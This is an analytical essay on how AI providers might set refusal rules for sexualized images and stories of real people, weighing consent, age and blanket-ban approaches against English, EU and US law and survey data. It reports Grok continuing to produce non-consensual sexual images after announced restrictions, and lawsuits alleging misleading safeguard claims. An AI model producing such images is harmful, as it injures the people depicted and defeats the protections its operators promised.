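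How this works is less clear when the husband asks an AI system. The law firm Mills & Reeve asks whether Grok's user or the company behind it "creates" an image, and argues that the user would commit the requesting offence either way. That conclusion is more likely to hold for a public reply on X, which other people can read, than for a private chat, which may not count as a request to "persons".

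The provider's legal position depends on whether it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use, and accepting the husband's word would probably not be enough. Courts may eventually have more guidance, because the Crime and Policing Act requires the government to review how internet services verify the age and consent of people in pornography. The Act also lets ministers impose verification duties, including for cases where someone withdraws consent. Those duties would apply to published pornography, but they could influence what courts expect of an image generator.

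### Swimwear and underwear

English law is the only one of the three that might cover a picture of a celebrity in a bikini. A New Statesman article (2026) suggests that Grok's underwear images could be unlawful, but that its bikini images might be lawful unless the prompts produced a clearly sexual scene.

A provider that blurs part of a nude before delivering it could still be delivering an intimate image. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, intimate parts still count as exposed if an object or a digital blur hides an area no larger than underwear would cover.

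The case is harder if the celebrity has modelled underwear. The creation offence does not cover an edit that shows nothing intimate beyond what the original photograph showed, and the Act treats parts covered only by underwear as exposed. Someone who turned the underwear picture into a nude could therefore argue that he had added nothing intimate. The better reading is that the edit did add something, because the original did not show her bare body. The EU wording avoids this argument because it covers any edit that increases exposure.

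People may also have a remedy outside the intimate-image laws. Computer Weekly reports on a data-protection claim brought against xAI on behalf of the British MP Jess Asato over Grok deepfakes. The case concerns whether the company used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, which doesn't depend on which parts of the body an image shows. If the claim succeeds, it could help people shown in swimwear in images that fall outside the criminal law, but the court has not yet decided it.

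### Erotica about a named adult

Suppose a user asks for an explicit story about a living actor. The image laws barely cover text. Obscenity law can apply to it, but the legal test does not depend on whether the actor consented. In *R v Walker* (2009), English prosecutors had charged a man over a violent sexual story he published online about the members of the pop group Girls Aloud. The test was whether the story would tend to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. Prosecutors dropped the case after the defence produced expert evidence that young fans were unlikely to find the story by accident.

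A consent rule is therefore much stricter than the law here, and can be too strict. A woman writing a memoir may need to describe a sexual relationship with a former partner who would rather she didn't. If the model required his consent, he could veto her account of her own life. In *Bonome v. Kaysen* (2004), a Massachusetts court dismissed a privacy claim by a former boyfriend of the writer Susanna Kaysen, whose memoir had described how a painful medical condition affected their sex life. She had not named him, although people who knew the couple could recognise him. The court gave weight to her right to tell her own story and to the public interest in the subject.

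A provider could require consent for invented sexual scenes about real people but not for a non-graphic account of the user's own experience. The model could also suggest changing a former partner's name. A user could present a fantasy about a colleague as a memoir, so the model should still decline to write explicit scenes about the colleague.

A couple's request for an erotic story about themselves is different because the model has to judge whether both people agreed. With the illustrative five-to-one ratio of harm to benefit used earlier for a written love scene, the probability of consent would need to be about 83%. The user's word alone may not make consent even that likely, but the model could write the story with invented names, and the couple would lose little.

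### The dead and accidental likenesses

English law is unclear on whether the creation offence covers images of dead people. The offence applies to an image of "another person" who does not consent, and a dead person cannot consent. But the Sexual Offences Act uses the words "a dead person" in a separate offence concerning corpses, which suggests that "another person" means someone living.

A widow might ask for a nude portrait of her late husband, who agreed to such pictures while alive. His agreement could still count under a consent rule, since he never withdrew it. But he can't confirm that he agreed, and someone else could tell the same story about a person who never did.

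For an invented adult, a refusal rule depends on whether the user meant to depict a real one, much as the New South Wales law does. A user who asks for a picture of an imaginary woman doesn't mean to depict his neighbour just because the woman happens to look like her. But if he notices the likeness and asks the model to match the neighbour's hair, he does mean to depict her, and the model should refuse.

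England's sharing offence covers a picture that "appears to show" another person, so the user could commit it later by sending the accidental likeness to friends as a picture of his neighbour.

None of the three laws covers a nude caricature of a politician, so a provider that refuses to make one is making its own choice about taste and dignity.

### One provider, several countries

A provider that serves several countries can follow the strictest law everywhere, vary its rule by place or set a rule of its own.

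No single law is the strictest on every point. England's law covers underwear, Australia's can cover the removal of a hijab, and the EU's covers audio and has the most demanding definition of consent. Minnesota's ban, on hold during xAI's appeal, has no consent exception. A provider that combined the strictest parts of each would have close to a blanket rule for realistic images. That rule would be simple to test, and most users would know what is allowed, but adults everywhere would be refused images that their own countries permit. It would also barely cover text, so the provider would still need its own rule against written material that sexualizes children.

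The size of the penalties gives large companies a reason to follow EU law in particular. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine of 7% is €700 million, probably far more than it could earn from consensual nudes.

X partly varied its rule by place in January 2026. Its restriction on editing pictures of real people applied generally, but it limited others, on creating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, to certain jurisdictions, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. This approach preserves more lawful uses, but it has several weaknesses:

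- A user can hide their location.
- The rule depends on where the user is, while the harm falls on the person depicted. If a model lets an American user make a nude of a woman in Manchester, English restrictions on the service do nothing for her.
- Some laws apply across borders. The EU's AI Act can cover a foreign provider if people use its system's output in the EU. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a British company can commit the offence of supplying an intimate-image generator through what it does abroad.
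- The law keeps changing. Bailie reports that Northern Ireland's justice minister plans new offences covering both making and requesting these images, and that Scotland has consulted on similar ones.

A provider can avoid tracking every change in the law if its own rule is at least as strict as the laws that apply to it. For example, it could refuse sexual material about minors in every medium and realistic nudes of identifiable adults everywhere, then use its judgement about caricatures and stories. It could add local restrictions where a law goes further, such as England's law on depictions of people in underwear.

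The company must also enforce the rule it advertises. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok, alleging that the companies behind it misled consumers about their safeguards against non-consensual sexual images and CSAM (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice. The courts have not ruled on either claim. If the claim about misleading consumers succeeds, a provider could be liable for promising a strict rule and failing to apply it, even where no intimate-image law required the rule.

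## The case for each rule

People who agree that a model must never sexualize a real child disagree about why, and about what should protect adults. Victims' advocates mostly base their arguments on consent. Several child-protection groups want to ban the tools outright, while critics of broad bans worry that they would also restrict lawful expression.

### Consent as the reason

"The only relevant factor in sexual offending is consent," said Rebecca Hitchen of the End Violence Against Women Coalition (2025), a British campaign group, when the government dropped its plan to make prosecutors prove a motive. McGlynn (2025), in *Parliament Debates Proposed Deepfake Law*, argues that a consent-based law focuses on the harm to victims instead of the perpetrator's motives.

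The main strength of the consent rule is that it identifies who has been wronged. A rule against degrading images can't easily explain why a woman may commission a synthetic nude of herself but a colleague may not make the same picture without asking her.

The consent view also explains most of the age rule. Ding and colleagues note that the term "child pornography" has fallen out of favour because children cannot consent. On this view, a sexual image of a real child is wrong for the same reason as one of an unwilling adult, and the child's agreement could never make it acceptable.

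But the age rule also covers sexual images of invented children and of adults who ask to be made to look like children. A provider needs a reason other than consent to refuse these.

Some feminists have doubted that consent can make sexual depictions acceptable, even for adults. *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) describes the American disputes over pornography in the 1980s and 1990s, when anti-pornography activists argued that sexual depictions of women were inherently coercive, so women could not really consent to them. Their opponents called this paternalistic and warned that censorship would push production into a black market, where women would have less legal protection.

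The anti-pornography argument seems weak when a woman makes a synthetic image of herself, since no producer is paying her or telling her what to do. It is stronger when her partner keeps asking for one. This kind of pressure is a good reason to define consent strictly, as the EU does, but not to ignore what she says she wants.

The practical objection is that a model can't check whether someone has consented. Supporters can reply that a provider may assume consent is absent unless it has good evidence otherwise. Ordinary chatbots almost never have such evidence for nude images, so a provider that accepts the consent view would refuse nearly all requests for them.

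### Children as the only absolute line

A provider could instead make the ban on sexualizing minors its only absolute rule and let the model use judgement about adults. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec come close to this, although both companies also restrict sexual content about adults.

An absolute rule makes the most sense when exceptions are almost never justified and people will work hard to invent reasons for them. Both conditions hold for sexualized depictions of children. A persistent user can keep supplying new reasons to a model that weighs them, but has nothing to argue about if the model always refuses. Requests about adults include memoirs, political satire and medical illustrations, so a fixed refusal would be wrong much more often.

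The drawback is that adults depend on the judgement of whichever company built the model. Fontana and colleagues studied Grok for five weeks, starting a month after X announced restrictions, and found that it kept producing non-consensual images throughout. Not all the targets were famous. "I am proof that this can happen to anybody," said Molly Kelley, a survivor quoted by RAINN (2026), an American organisation against sexual violence.

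Defenders of this approach can answer that judgement need not be lenient. A model could presume strongly against making nudes of real adults and make exceptions only rarely. However, a user who knows that exceptions exist has a reason to keep looking for one. For realistic nudes, legitimate exceptions are so rare that a fixed rule would wrongly block few requests. The case for judgement is much stronger for written stories and caricatures.

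Child-protection groups don't generally argue that companies should decide for themselves whether to protect adults. For example, the child-safety organisation Thorn (2025) supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which protects adults as well as minors.

### Refusing every identifiable person

The closest public arguments for a blanket rule are about nudification apps. Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, called for a total ban on apps that make real people in photographs appear naked (BBC's *Call for ban on AI apps creating naked images of children*). She sees "no positive reason for these particular apps to exist" (LBC's *Ban AI 'nudification' apps enabling sexual abuse, Children's Commissioner says*). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, also thinks the apps "have no reason to exist as a product" (IWF's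 *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed*).

De Souza added that girls had told her they avoid posting pictures of themselves because of this technology. If so, the apps restrict many girls whom nobody has targeted, and punishing individual users would do little to reassure those girls.

RAINN makes a related argument about enforcement. In *MN HF 1606 RAINN Written Testimony March 26, 2026*, Johnson (2026) told Minnesota legislators that laws against distributors are ineffective because more than half of victims do not know who the perpetrator is. She compared nudification services to the chemicals used to make methamphetamine, which Minnesota targeted to cut off supply.

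The comparison works better for a dedicated nudification app than for a general image model, which has many other uses. It also fits a verified-consent rule better than a blanket ban. Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, is one of the main chemicals used to make methamphetamine, yet American pharmacies still sell it to customers who show identification.

Extending the argument from apps to general models is the author's own step, but there is a good case for it. A blanket rule protects adults without requiring the model to detect lies about consent. The model also doesn't have to judge whether someone in a photograph is 17 or 19, since it refuses either way. It still has to judge apparent age when the person is invented.

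People with legitimate uses lose the most. In a court filing quoted by Techdirt, xAI complains that Minnesota's law covers medical and religious illustrations, political parody and images that users make of themselves. A company rule as broad as that law would block the same material.

Mink and colleagues interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, including hobbyists, sex workers and moderators of large online communities. Many described sexual exploration, creative expression or technical experiments. Three said they had also made non-consensual images of real people. The researchers recruited from communities that prohibit such images, so the interviews can't show how common either use is.

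These interviews are a better argument against banning all sexual content than against a blanket rule, because a blanket rule would still let users depict invented adults. Mink and colleagues report that some companies and marketplaces responded to abuse by restricting sexual content in general, and that digital-rights groups objected. A provider can avoid much of that conflict by limiting its blanket rule to realistic sexual images of identifiable people. Satirists could still use caricature, and novelists could write about sex.

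Refusals may also provoke some people. A few of the creators interviewed became curious because of a general-purpose tool's safety filter. That is a real drawback, but it hardly justifies making the image for everyone who asks.

### Letting adults prove consent

The blanket rule most clearly harms adults who want sexualized pictures of themselves. A verified-consent rule would let them have these pictures, and it might also help sex workers sell synthetic images of themselves on their own terms. Mink and colleagues describe businesses that already help sex workers produce more content with AI. They also describe academic calls to include sex workers in developing the technology so that these workers share in the profits.

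None of the advocates or companies quoted here proposes verified consent as the general rule for sexual images, so the case for it is largely the author's. The argument is that it would be unfair for people who can show they have agreed to lose a lawful freedom because other people lie. The EU's ban reflects part of this argument by making an exception for consent.

The two main objections to verifying consent are about privacy and coercion. A service that verifies consent must collect sensitive data, but an adult who understands that risk can decide whether to take it. The coercion objection is harder to answer, because the person pressured into consenting is the one the check should protect.

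The available evidence strengthens this worry. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a survey by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues in which people who admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes most often targeted current or former sexual partners. An abusive partner is also the person best placed to make the victim complete a face check.

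Supporters could reply that a man who can force his partner through a face check can also force her to pose for a real photograph. That is sometimes true, but she may agree more readily to a quick face scan than to posing naked, especially if he misleads her about the picture he wants. Contacting her separately would reduce the risk that he pressures or deceives her.

### Intent and harm

A rule based on intent or harm allows the most expression, because the AI refuses only when a user seems malicious or the image seems likely to hurt someone. The British government initially rejected Baroness Owen's consent-based approach partly out of concern for freedom of expression, according to SWGfL, the charity that runs the Revenge Porn Helpline. xAI likewise objects that Minnesota's law requires neither fault nor distribution. These concerns matter more for legislation than for a refusal rule, because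 a refused user loses so little.

Many people who make these images may not have the motive that an intent rule covers. This may be a bigger problem than the usual objection, which is that people hide their motives. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, only 22% of those who had created sexual deepfakes and 26% of those who had shared them said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. Creators most often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, while sharers most often said it was for fun or as a joke.

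These percentages should be treated with caution because only about 3% of the 7,231 respondents admitted to any of this behaviour, so the figures on motive rest on a few hundred people at most. People may also be reluctant to admit malice. But an older estimate is consistent with them. MuckRock's *Revenge porn laws face an unexpected civil rights obstacle* reports that 79% of people who admitted uploading non-consensual pornography said they had only wanted to show friends and had not meant to hurt anyone.

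If most of these people were telling the truth, even a model that could detect intent perfectly would comply with many of their requests under a pure intent rule. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group that campaigns against image-based abuse, argues that unauthorized disclosure can cause immediate harm "no matter the motive".

A rule based on expected harm avoids that problem because it treats a joke and an act of revenge the same way if they would do the same damage. But it requires the model to predict what will happen to the image after the user downloads it. Whether the person depicted agreed is one of the best clues to harm, so a careful harm rule would still need to consider consent. Intent and harm are more useful as extra reasons to refuse than as necessary conditions for refusing.

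### What the public thinks

Surveys partly support the consent view. Brigham and colleagues, in *Violation of my body* (2024), asked 315 people in the United States how they would feel about someone making deepfakes of them without consent. Respondents strongly opposed creating the images and were even more opposed to sharing them, particularly if they showed a sexual act. The most common objection was the lack of consent. The creator's intent affected views of making an image more than views of sharing it. Some respondents were more willing to accept people seeking out such images.

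Later and larger surveys also find that context matters. *It's still abuse* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, apparently the same people as in the study of perpetrators. Respondents judged deepfakes of intimate partners more harshly than deepfakes of celebrities, and images for personal use less harshly than images meant for distribution. A simple consent rule would treat all these alike. However, respondents may have been judging how bad each act was, and people can think one act is worse than another but still want a model to refuse both.

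*Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. About a quarter thought it was legally and morally acceptable to make, view, share or sell sexual deepfakes, even without the depicted person's consent, or felt neutral about it. Yet 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful. Most also thought that some other crimes, such as having a phone stolen, were more harmful, so the 92% figure does not show how seriously people take the harm.

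Teenagers can be victims of these tools as well as users. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of those who had seen AI-generated pornography, 82% thought creating it without consent should be illegal, although 23% believed AI nudes were less harmful than real ones.

The polling company YouGov has asked more directly what AI tools should be allowed to make. The table shows the share of adults who said a tool or its maker should not be allowed to generate each kind of content. The American figures come from YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), and the British ones from its survey during the Grok controversy.

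| Content | United States, April 2026 | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit content of children | 92% | Between 92% and 97% |
| "Undressed" images of children | 90% | 96% |
| Sexually explicit content of real adults without their consent | 88% | Between 92% and 97% |
| "Undressed" images of adults | 76% | 87% |
| Realistic images of public figures | 59% | 72% |

"Undressed" here means images in underwear, lingerie or bikinis, without nudity. The American question about these images of adults did not mention consent, and 76% of respondents opposed them. They could support a blanket rule, but many may have assumed that the person pictured had not agreed, especially after months of news about Grok. Neither poll's results cover an adult who asks for such a picture of herself, the case where a blanket rule and a consent rule differ.

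The last row is a reason not to set rules by poll alone, since a ban on all realistic images of public figures would cover a picture of a president giving a speech. Some concern about likenesses has nothing to do with sex. *Big margins support protections against AI-powered "deepfakes" on social media, survey finds* (Boston University, 2025) reports that 84% of Americans surveyed wanted people to be protected from unauthorized use of their voice and visual likeness.

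### The reason for a rule and the test that applies it

Much of the conflict between consent rules and blanket rules disappears once we separate the reason for a rule from the test a model uses to apply it. The age rule already separates the two. The main reason for it is that children can't consent, but the test is whether the person is under 18.

A provider may refuse to make realistic nudes of adults because the people shown have probably not consented, even though its model checks only whether they are real and identifiable. This check will sometimes block images of people who did consent, just as an age limit of 18 excludes some mature 17-year-olds. Images that resemble a real person by accident will remain difficult to judge.

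According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X responded to the Grok controversy by saying it would remove posts containing nudity if the subject had not consented, but its restriction on Grok's edits covered every real person. The difference makes sense because the person shown in a post can complain that she never agreed to it, whereas Grok has to accept or refuse a request before she knows about it.

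A law's test needs to match its purpose more closely than a company policy's does. Minnesota's legislators wanted to stop non-consensual images, but their law's test does not include consent. Masnick warns on Techdirt that if the courts strike the law down for being too broad, people may wrongly conclude that the courts have approved nudification apps. A company that adopts the same test risks annoying some customers, but they can use another service, and the company does not threaten anyone with a $500,000 penalty.

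A provider can also combine several rules. The combination below is the author's own, and none of the groups quoted here has endorsed it.

| Request | Test the model applies | Reason for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Any sexualized depiction of a minor | The person is, or appears to be, under 18 | Children cannot consent, and realistic images of invented children are hard to tell from real abuse |
| Realistic nude or sexual image of an adult | The person is real and identifiable | Consent is essential, and the model usually cannot confirm it |
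| Caricature, written story or swimwear edit of an adult | Judgement about context, explicitness, likely consent and any sign of malice | Consent still matters, but mistakes usually do less damage and refusals block more legitimate work |

The model should apply the age test first, so that a teenager's agreement, or a user's claim that she agreed, never affects the answer. It also needs to reapply the tests whenever the user changes the request, because someone might start with a caricature of a politician and ask for a more realistic body one edit at a time.

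The last row leaves the most room for inconsistent answers. A provider could avoid this by refusing every request in that row, but it would then block the memoirist and the cartoonist.

A provider's reason for the rule also affects what it counts as a mistake. A provider that objects to sexual content as such would count refusing a woman who wants a nude of herself as a success. A provider concerned with consent should see the same refusal as a mistake, which it accepts because it can't check her claim. It should measure how often this happens, and relax the rule if a safe and reliable check becomes available.
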